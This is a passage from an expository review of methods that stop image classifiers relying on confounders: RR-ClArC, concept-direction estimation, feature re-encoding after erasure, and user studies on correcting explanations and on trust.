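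Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, used such directions in an attribution penalty called RR-ClArC. Their estimate of the direction is

h = Σ (a(x) − ā)(t − t̄),

where a(x) is the list of activations for image x, t is 1 if the image contains the artefact and 0 otherwise, and the bars denote averages. The result points from the average activations without the artefact to the average activations with it. The penalty is

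L_RR = (∇ₐf(a(x)) · h)²,

where f is the part of the network above the chosen layer. The dot product measures how much the output changes when the activations move slightly along h. If the two features of the two-feature model are the activations and h is (0, 1), the penalty on the logit is w₂², or 4 for the weights (1, 2). Like the RRR loss, it measures only small changes, so a value of zero does not prove that the output is independent of the artefact.

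When the gradients of several classes are added up, as in the RRR loss, positive and negative ones can cancel. Dreyer and colleagues found that giving each class's gradient a random sign, drawn anew for every image, worked better. Averaged over these signs, the square of the sum equals the sum of the squares, so nothing cancels.

The penalty can also apply to a single class. In one experiment, a timestamp was a confounder for photographs of tench, a fish, but related features help the model recognise digital clocks. Penalising only the "tench" output corrected the error without reducing accuracy on classes that need those features.

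Dreyer and colleagues compared RR-ClArC with the RRR loss and two related methods, P-ClArC and A-ClArC. P-ClArC removes the component along h from the activations at test time. A-ClArC adds the artefact's component to the activations of every training image without changing the labels, which amounts to making counterexamples inside the network. Two of the four artefacts covered the whole image: a brightness shift in hand X-rays and a message hidden in the least significant bits of skin-lesion photographs. The other two were the timestamp and, in the CelebA portraits, shirt collars, which rarely appear with blond hair. The table gives a VGG-16 network's percentage accuracy on test images that all contain the artefact.

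| Correction | Brightness | Hidden message | Timestamp | Collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 | 34.9 | 43.5 | 82.8 |
| RRR | 49.8 | 42.8 | 49.6 | 91.2 |
| P-ClArC | 77.4 | 49.0 | 62.6 | 60.8 |
| A-ClArC | 69.0 | 49.5 | 60.9 | 90.4 |
| RR-ClArC | 77.7 | 57.0 | 62.6 | 92.6 |

With the brightness artefact, RR-ClArC nearly matched the network's 78.8% accuracy on clean images. With the hidden message, it recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. RRR did little against either artefact because its mask had to cover the entire image. Across three architectures and four artefacts, RR-ClArC had the highest accuracy on artefact images in every case, with one tie. It lowered accuracy on clean images by up to 5.5 percentage points.

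RR-ClArC also added less computation than RRR, because its extra backward pass stops at the chosen layer. It lengthened training of the VGG-16 by about 20%, compared with 73% for RRR. But in Delzer and Bender's comparison, it scored lower on average than CFKD, which generates counterexamples.

### Why the direction has to be precise

The images used to estimate a direction can be confounded. Suppose that 90 of 100 images in class 1 contain an artefact, but only 10 of 100 in class 0 do. Let one activation equal 1 for class 1 and another equal 1 when the artefact is present, with both 0 otherwise. The average activations are (0.9, 1) with the artefact and (0.1, 0) without it. The estimated direction is the difference, (0.8, 1), which mixes the artefact with the relevant feature. A linear output with weights w has no gradient along this direction if w₂ = −0.8w₁, so the penalty can push the model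 to treat the artefact as evidence against class 1. Delzer and Bender recommend estimating the direction from images of one class, which gives (0, 1) in this example.

Most researchers find a CAV by training a linear classifier, such as an SVM, to detect the concept from the activations, and using its weights as the direction. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows that these weights can detect a concept very well but still point in the wrong direction, because the classifier also uses activations that help it cancel out unrelated variation.

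For example, suppose an artefact adds 1 to the first of two activations and leaves the second alone. Both also vary for other reasons, with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The second activation helps predict the variation in the first that is unrelated to the artefact, so the best linear detector subtracts some of it and has weights proportional to (1, −0.8). If a model's output weights are (0.8, 1), their dot product with the detector's weights is zero, so the penalty is zero even though adding the artefact raises the output by 0.8. The difference between the average activations with and without the artefact is (1, 0), the true direction, and a penalty along it would detect the problem.

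Pahde and colleagues call the detector's weights a filter and the difference of averages a pattern. To test both as estimates of a concept's direction, they added artefacts to images and recorded how the activations changed. Patterns matched these changes better than SVM filters did in every convolutional layer of a VGG-16, on three datasets, although the filters were better at detecting the concept. A detector's accuracy therefore doesn't show that its weights point in the right direction. *Probing the Probes* (2025) similarly finds that classifiers trained to detect a concept often score well while relying heavily on features that only correlate with it.

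The choice of direction also affected the correction. Pahde and colleagues applied RR-ClArC with both kinds of direction to hand X-rays with a brightness artefact and skin-lesion images with an added timestamp. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on images with the artefact, then on clean images.

| Network and direction | Brightness | Timestamp |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, uncorrected | 48 / 76 | 54 / 84 |
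| ResNet-18, SVM filter | 73 / 74 | 59 / 82 |
| ResNet-18, pattern | 67 / 75 | 73 / 76 |
| EfficientNet-B0, uncorrected | 46 / 79 | 55 / 87 |
| EfficientNet-B0, SVM filter | 50 / 79 | 54 / 87 |
| EfficientNet-B0, pattern | 61 / 74 | 61 / 86 |

The pattern did better than the filter on the artefact images in three of the four comparisons, and the filter had hardly any effect with EfficientNet. But the pattern also reduced accuracy on clean images more in three of the four. Pahde and colleagues suggest that the exception, brightness with ResNet-18, may be due to other relevant signals correlated with the artefact's direction.

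Penalising a single direction may also not be enough. Fel and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Doctors treat this condition with a drain, which is visible in the X-ray. In the 1,152 training images, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did. The uncorrected classifier was right on 33.3% of the worst group, while one trained on balanced data was right on 56.0%. Penalising the direction for drains closed most of this gap.

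In another version, nobody labelled the drains. A separate network broke the activations down into 12,288 features, and a language model then scored how likely each of the most predictive features was to be spurious, based on where it appeared in the images. The program used these scores to find the directions to penalise. Eight directions worked better than one, which Fel and colleagues suggest may be because drains vary in side and position, or because the language model had identified other confounders, such as electrode leads and image borders. Some versions matched or exceeded the balanced classifier. However, each test group contained only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

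### How a network rebuilds the feature

RR-ClArC freezes every layer up to the one where it measures the confounder's direction. The reason, which Delzer and Bender give for P-ClArC, is that those layers could otherwise learn a new representation of the confounder that no longer lies along the old direction. Fel and colleagues measured this happening.

Their main test used a version of Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the 2,066 training images, every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. The network was DINOv2, a large pre-trained image model, and all its layers could change during training. To find the background's direction, they showed the network 64 other birds, each on both backgrounds, and averaged the difference in activations. The test images also showed each bird on both backgrounds.

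Without correction, worst-group accuracy was 51.6%. With a penalty at the last layer and the background's direction re-estimated every 100 steps, it was between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the penalty. When Fel and colleagues kept the original direction throughout, accuracy still rose at first, but as the output became insensitive to that direction, the network encoded the background along another, where the penalty did not apply.

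A small change to the two-feature model shows how this happens. The model now has a hidden layer between the inputs and the logit, with one unit that copies x₁ and another that copies x₂. The logit is the first unit plus twice the second. An eraser replaces the penalty and always sets the second unit to zero, which is the limit of a very strong penalty on that unit. For the input (1, 1) with label 1, the logit is now 1 and p is 0.731.

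The confounder x₂ no longer affects the logit, and its weight to the first unit is zero. But the derivative of the loss with respect to this weight is (p − y)w₁x₂, or −0.269, so one gradient step of size 1 raises the weight to 0.269. The confounder then contributes about 17% of the logit through the first unit. The erased unit has not changed, so checking it alone would not reveal the problem.

Fel and colleagues prove the general result for a network with two linear layers. The weights that carry the unwanted feature x_u change at the rate

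−(Pw) · E[δx_u],

where w is the list of output weights and P removes the erased direction from it. For cross-entropy, δ is p − y, and E denotes the average over the data. The old encoding receives no gradient. A new one grows along Pw, the direction in which the output already reads the relevant features, and it starts growing at the first step even if the erasure was perfect. In a residual network, where each block adds its result to a shared set of activations, every block below the eraser receives a similar push.

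The rate is zero when the errors δ are uncorrelated with the unwanted feature. If the relevant features can make up for the missing one, the pressure to rebuild it therefore weakens as the model learns to use them. Fel and colleagues analyse this for a linear model with a squared-error loss, in which the unwanted feature also helps predict the label. If its correlation with a combination of the relevant features is 0.9, the model at one point in training has recovered about 95% of the lost performance, measured by the loss, but only about half of its former reliance on the unwanted feature. Stopping there would preserve part of the correction, but if training continues to convergence, the model returns to its original reliance.

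### Refitting the direction

One remedy is to re-estimate the direction as it moves. On Waterbirds, re-estimating every 50 steps was enough to track it. Worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first update and stayed there. With 5,000 steps between updates, the network's reliance on the background returned each time. The right interval depends on how fast the network rebuilds the feature, which depends on the learning rate and on how much the feature would reduce the loss.

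Refitting more often can cause another problem, at least for an eraser. Fel and colleagues trained a small residual network on six relevant features and one unwanted feature, all independent and all useful for predicting the label. The best possible accuracy was 80.6% with the unwanted feature and 65.2% without it. They then erased the unwanted feature's direction and refitted the eraser at different intervals.

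With 20 or more steps between refits, the network rebuilt the feature in a form that a linear detector could read almost perfectly. Each new erasure removed the feature along with some of the relevant features, which by then shared its direction, and accuracy fell to about 50%. With refits at least every 10 steps, a linear detector found almost nothing, but accuracy right after a new erasure was 80%. The network was still using the feature, and a small neural network trained as a detector could recover it with an R² of 0.99, where 1 is perfect.

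The network had encoded the unwanted feature as an approximate product with the relevant features. Suppose x_u and a relevant feature c are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and one activation holds their product x_u·c. Its average is zero whether x_u is +1 or −1, so an eraser based on the difference of averages removes nothing. A later layer that also has access to c can recover x_u by multiplying by c again, because c² = 1. When Fel and colleagues removed the non-linear layer above the eraser, the network could no longer decode the product, and accuracy fell to 50%.

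These figures come from a single run. In a second version with five runs, refitting every 20 steps also led to the non-linear encoding, so the refitting interval at which the network switches is not fixed. The experiment is also a harder case than most corrections, because the relevant features could not replace the information in the erased one. In Waterbirds, the relevant features are sufficient because the bird alone determines the label.

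However, a similar encoding appeared in DINOv2 when Fel and colleagues applied an eraser called LEACE to the ninth block, an intermediate layer. LEACE makes the average activations equal for both backgrounds. A refitted linear detector then had an AUC of only 0.59 for the background at that layer, while a non-linear one was above 0.98. Two layers later, linear detectors could identify the background again.

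Penalties at the same layer corrected the network better than the erasers. They left the background readable along its original direction but reduced its effect on the output, and worst-group accuracy ranged from 85.9% to 93.8%. The most accurate penalty replaces the activation along the direction with the value from another image and penalises the change in the output, which resembles training on a counterexample. The least accurate penalises the product of the activation and the gradient along the direction. When Fel and colleagues used this product at the last layer, the network reduced the penalty by no longer encoding the background. A penalty on the gradient alone left the background in the activations but stopped it from affecting the output.

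## Can people give the corrections these methods need?

In most experiments so far, a program took the user's place and supplied perfect masks. A real user has to realise that an explanation is wrong and then mark the irrelevant part accurately, often on many images. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained classifiers on crowd workers' corrections in 2016, but the user studies below only measured what people believed or marked, without training a model on their corrections.

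### Seventeen students and a toy classifier

In 2018 Teso and Kersting gave a questionnaire to 17 undergraduates from an introductory course on deep learning. The students learned that an image of 3 by 3 black and white pixels was positive if both top corners were white. They then watched three sessions of five images each, in which a system tried to learn this rule. Every session had the same images, predictions and correct labels. The first three predictions were wrong and the last two were right.

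The sessions differed only in their explanations. The first had none, while the other two highlighted the two most relevant pixels. In the second session, from the fourth image onwards, these pixels were the top corners. In the third, the highlights never settled on the corners. The table shows how many students answered "yes" after each session.

| Question | No explanations | Explanations converge on the rule | Explanations do not converge |
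|---|---|---|---|
| Did the system learn to classify correctly? | 11 (65%) | 13 (76%) | 5 (29%) |
| Did it learn the correct rule? | 6 (35%) | 11 (65%) | 2 (12%) |
| Would you like to test it on ten more images? | 14 (82%) | 12 (71%) | 7 (41%) |

With so few students, some of these differences could be chance. A sign test uses only the students who changed their answer between two sessions, and gives the probability of a split at least this lopsided if changes in both directions were equally common. The published totals don't show which students changed, so they give only a range for this probability. For the fall from 11 to 2 in the second row, it is between 0.4% and about 2%. For the rise from 6 to 11, it is at least 6%. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that students trusted the system less when its explanations were wrong, but weak evidence that they trusted it more with correct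 explanations than with none.

This is not evidence that people can correct a model, because the students did not correct anything. They also knew the rule in advance and had only nine pixels to check.

### How accurately people correct an explanation

*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, from December 2025, tested how 713 online participants corrected explanations. They saw heavily blurred photographs, each containing one face and a box that supposedly showed which part of the image had led a classifier to detect the face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it onto the face, and could not resize it. The classifier was fictitious, so the researchers controlled every error in the boxes.

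They were looking for order effects, in which the sequence of examples influences people's judgement. The survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes an earlier experiment that found a strong one. People who saw a system's strengths first relied on it too much and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated it. Participants in that experiment, however, chose which items to inspect and could not correct the system.

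The first of the 2025 experiments had 359 participants, who each checked 40 images in one session. Overall, the box was correct in 60% of the images, but this share either rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second, stayed constant, or fell from 80% to 40%. The second experiment had 354 participants and two sessions of 40 images. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were correct, depending on the group. The researchers then pretended to update the model and showed all groups the same second session, in which 60% of the boxes were correct.

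*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* measures feedback accuracy as the share of the true box around the face that the participant's box covers. It also uses a behavioural measure of trust, called agreement, which is the share of the model's box that the participant's box covers. A questionnaire measured stated trust and perceived accuracy on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Model improves | Constant | Model gets worse |
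|---|---|---|---|
| **Within one session** | | | |
| Feedback accuracy | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Agreement with misplaced boxes, difficult images | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Questionnaire | 3.06 | 3.11 | 3.13 |
| **Second of two sessions** | | | |
| Feedback accuracy | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Agreement, all images | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Questionnaire | 3.38 | 3.43 | 3.34 |

The only clear order effect is in the second row. People who saw most of the errors early were less inclined to accept a misplaced box later, when the image was hard to read. The difference is five percentage points. Half of the misplaced boxes overlapped the face by 25% and the other half didn't overlap it at all, so someone who corrected every box perfectly would have scored about 0.125. Seeing errors early therefore brought people slightly closer to the right answer.

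Between sessions, order had no significant effect on agreement. It had a statistically significant effect on feedback accuracy in both experiments, but only in combination with whether the box was correct. For misplaced boxes in the second experiment, accuracy was 0.68, 0.69 and 0.70 in the three groups, and the researchers suspect that differences this small could be noise.

Image difficulty mattered far more. In the first experiment, feedback accuracy was 0.88 on easy images and 0.62 on difficult ones. Participants also made some correct explanations worse. When the box started in the right place on a difficult image, their final box covered only 67% of the face on average. If training treated everything outside that box as irrelevant, it would penalise the model for using the rest of the face.

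These figures are hard to apply to a radiologist marking a scan. The blur and the time limit made the task harder than it needed to be, but finding a face takes no expertise, unlike deciding which part of a lung is irrelevant.

### What correcting a model does to trust

Correcting a model may also lower people's trust in it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020), 153 people checked the results of a simulated face detector. Some could correct its boxes, while others only judged whether each result was right. Those who made corrections trusted the detector less and thought it less accurate, even when its accuracy was improving.

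Later results are less clear. The first experiment in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) extends the earlier one and reuses part of its data. Among its 107 participants, neither trust nor estimated accuracy differed significantly between the two kinds of feedback, although the abstract reports that both fell. People who corrected boxes, however, had a more negative impression of how the detector had changed over time.

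Two further experiments, with 144 and 94 participants, used a classifier that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. It displayed the five words that contributed most to each prediction, and some participants could replace them with better ones. Doing so had no measurable effect on trust or estimated accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that choosing the most relevant words feels less like fixing obvious mistakes because it is partly a matter of opinion. The tasks also differ because the words explain a prediction, whereas a box around a face is part of the prediction.

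All groups in the text experiments believed the classifier was improving, even though its accuracy stayed at 80%. This included people who had no reason to think it was being updated. A user who wrongly believes a model is improving might stop correcting it too early.

### Narrative bias

The examples users see can also give them a false impression of the model. Rules that select uncertain examples tend to miss inputs the model classifies confidently. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, call the result narrative bias: the model can look better to users than it is, because they don't see its confident mistakes.

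Their example has 941 blue points and 100 red ones, with the red points in 25 small clusters on a grid. After about ten labelled examples, an SVM has found a few of the clusters and classifies the rest of the plane as blue with high confidence. The selection rule then keeps choosing points at the edges of the known clusters. The model soon predicts and explains these points well, so the user may conclude that it works everywhere.

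A follow-up, *Machine Guides, Human Supervises* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020), measures the bias as the model's F1 score on the selected examples minus its F1 score on the test data. On the red and blue points, the bias averaged 0.34 over 100 rounds. The model averaged 0.52 on the test data, so it averaged about 0.86 on the selected examples.

The bias was absent on 12 of 15 ordinary datasets, where the selected examples made the model look worse than it was, as expected when a rule selects uncertain cases. It appeared on all 15 when Popordanoska and colleagues flipped the labels of ten small clusters in each dataset and gave those examples extra weight. Some of the published values for these altered datasets are far above 1, which is impossible for a difference between F1 scores, so only their sign is informative.

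A model that relies on a confounder is at risk of the same problem. Popordanoska and colleagues argue that explanations, like predictions, can create narrative bias, but they measured only the bias from predictions.

Their remedy is explanatory guided learning, in which the user chooses the examples with the help of a global explanation. This is a simple summary of the whole model, unlike an attribution map, which explains one prediction. In the second paper, each round has four steps:

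1. Train the model on the labelled data.
2. Fit a small decision tree that imitates the model, and turn it into a list of rules, usually between 5 and 30.
3. Show the user each rule with the examples it covers.
4. Ask for an example that a rule gets wrong, and add it to the training data with its correct label.

One rule, from a dataset of hepatitis patients, predicts death for anyone aged between 38.5 and 48.5 whose alkaline phosphate level is above 73. A doctor can judge such a rule without looking at every patient. The method depends on the user choosing the examples. If the selection rule still chose them, the user might find a mistake in the global explanation, but the model would not be trained on the examples needed to correct it.

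The summary also limits what the user can correct. Suppose it disagrees with the model on at most a share ρ of inputs, and a summary of the perfect classifier would be equally close to that classifier. Once the user has corrected every visible mistake, the two summaries are identical. The model and the perfect classifier can each still differ from this summary on up to a share ρ of inputs, so the model's error can reach 2ρ. With ρ = 0.1, the model could be wrong on 20% of inputs even though the user sees no mistakes in its rules.

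On the red and blue points, guided learning raised the average F1 score to 0.70, compared with 0.52 for uncertainty-based selection. The two were close on most ordinary datasets, and guided learning was slightly worse on German credit data. Guided learning's narrative bias on the points was −0.69, almost as low as possible, because the simulated user deliberately picked mistakes. Those examples alone would make the model look very poor, so the user has to judge it by the rules.

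The simulated user knew every correct label and usually found the worst rule. Popordanoska and colleagues also simulated less attentive users and found little loss of accuracy, but they did not test real users. They acknowledge that reading a global explanation takes more effort than checking one prediction, and suggest showing it only occasionally, between rounds of ordinary selection.

### Reducing the cost of masks

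A user who recognises every mistake still has to draw the masks. *Learning from Exemplary Explanations* (Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee, 2023) cites a project that collected annotations on 3,000 chest X-rays to remove spurious correlations from a classifier. At one minute per image, that would take 50 hours of an expert's time.

Their alternative needs only two explanations, one good and one bad. They multiply each Grad-CAM map by its image and compare the result with the same product for the two chosen examples:

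L_exp = Σₙ max(d(xₙ, good) − d(xₙ, bad) + 1, 0),

where d is the distance between the products, pixel by pixel. The loss is zero once an image's product is closer to the good example than to the bad one by at least 1. Because the products contain the X-rays themselves, the distance also depends on how similar the patients' images are.

In the 2023 test, a network sorted X-rays into four classes. On average, the share of the relevant region that its maps highlighted rose only from 0.685 to 0.705, while accuracy on 800 test images fell from 95% to 91%. Hagos and colleagues suggest that the original network may have benefited from confounders such as text on the images, or that the two examples were poorly chosen. A program picked the examples using radiologists' masks, so the experiment did not test whether a person could find two suitable explanations among thousands.

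Feedback is also easier to give when a method tolerates imprecision. Hagos, Belton and colleagues (2023) observe in *Distance-Aware eXplanation Based Learning* that Grad-CAM maps have blurred edges, whereas masks have sharp ones. Their loss therefore penalises attribution on a confounder in proportion to its distance from the centre of the relevant object, so attribution that spills just over the object's edge adds little to the loss. But attribution on a confounder right beside the object, such as a ruler next to a skin lesion, also receives only a small penalty.

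Hagos and colleagues' loss requires more annotation than the RRR loss because it needs masks of both the confounder and the relevant object. It raised accuracy from 84.5% to 93.8% on photographs of trains and zebras, compared with 85.3% for RRR. But the patches added to these photographs had random brightness and therefore did not indicate the class, so the gain is weak evidence that the loss removes a confounder. The masks were also exact, so the experiment tested whether the loss tolerates blurred maps but did not test whether it tolerates careless marks by people.

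Automatic masks, like those Rieger and colleagues used for the coloured patches in skin images, avoid most of the drawing by hand. Salient ImageNet, the photograph collection that Heo and colleagues used, also has automatic masks, but for confounders that no simple rule can detect. To produce them, workers judged a network's internal features instead of individual images. For each feature, they looked at a few photographs that activated it strongly, with the responsible region highlighted, and decided whether that region belonged to the object. The feature's activation map then served as a mask on other photographs of the same class.

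So one judgement can cover many images, and the worker never draws an outline. But the masks are only as precise as the activation maps, and a confounder gets no mask if none of the examined features represents it.
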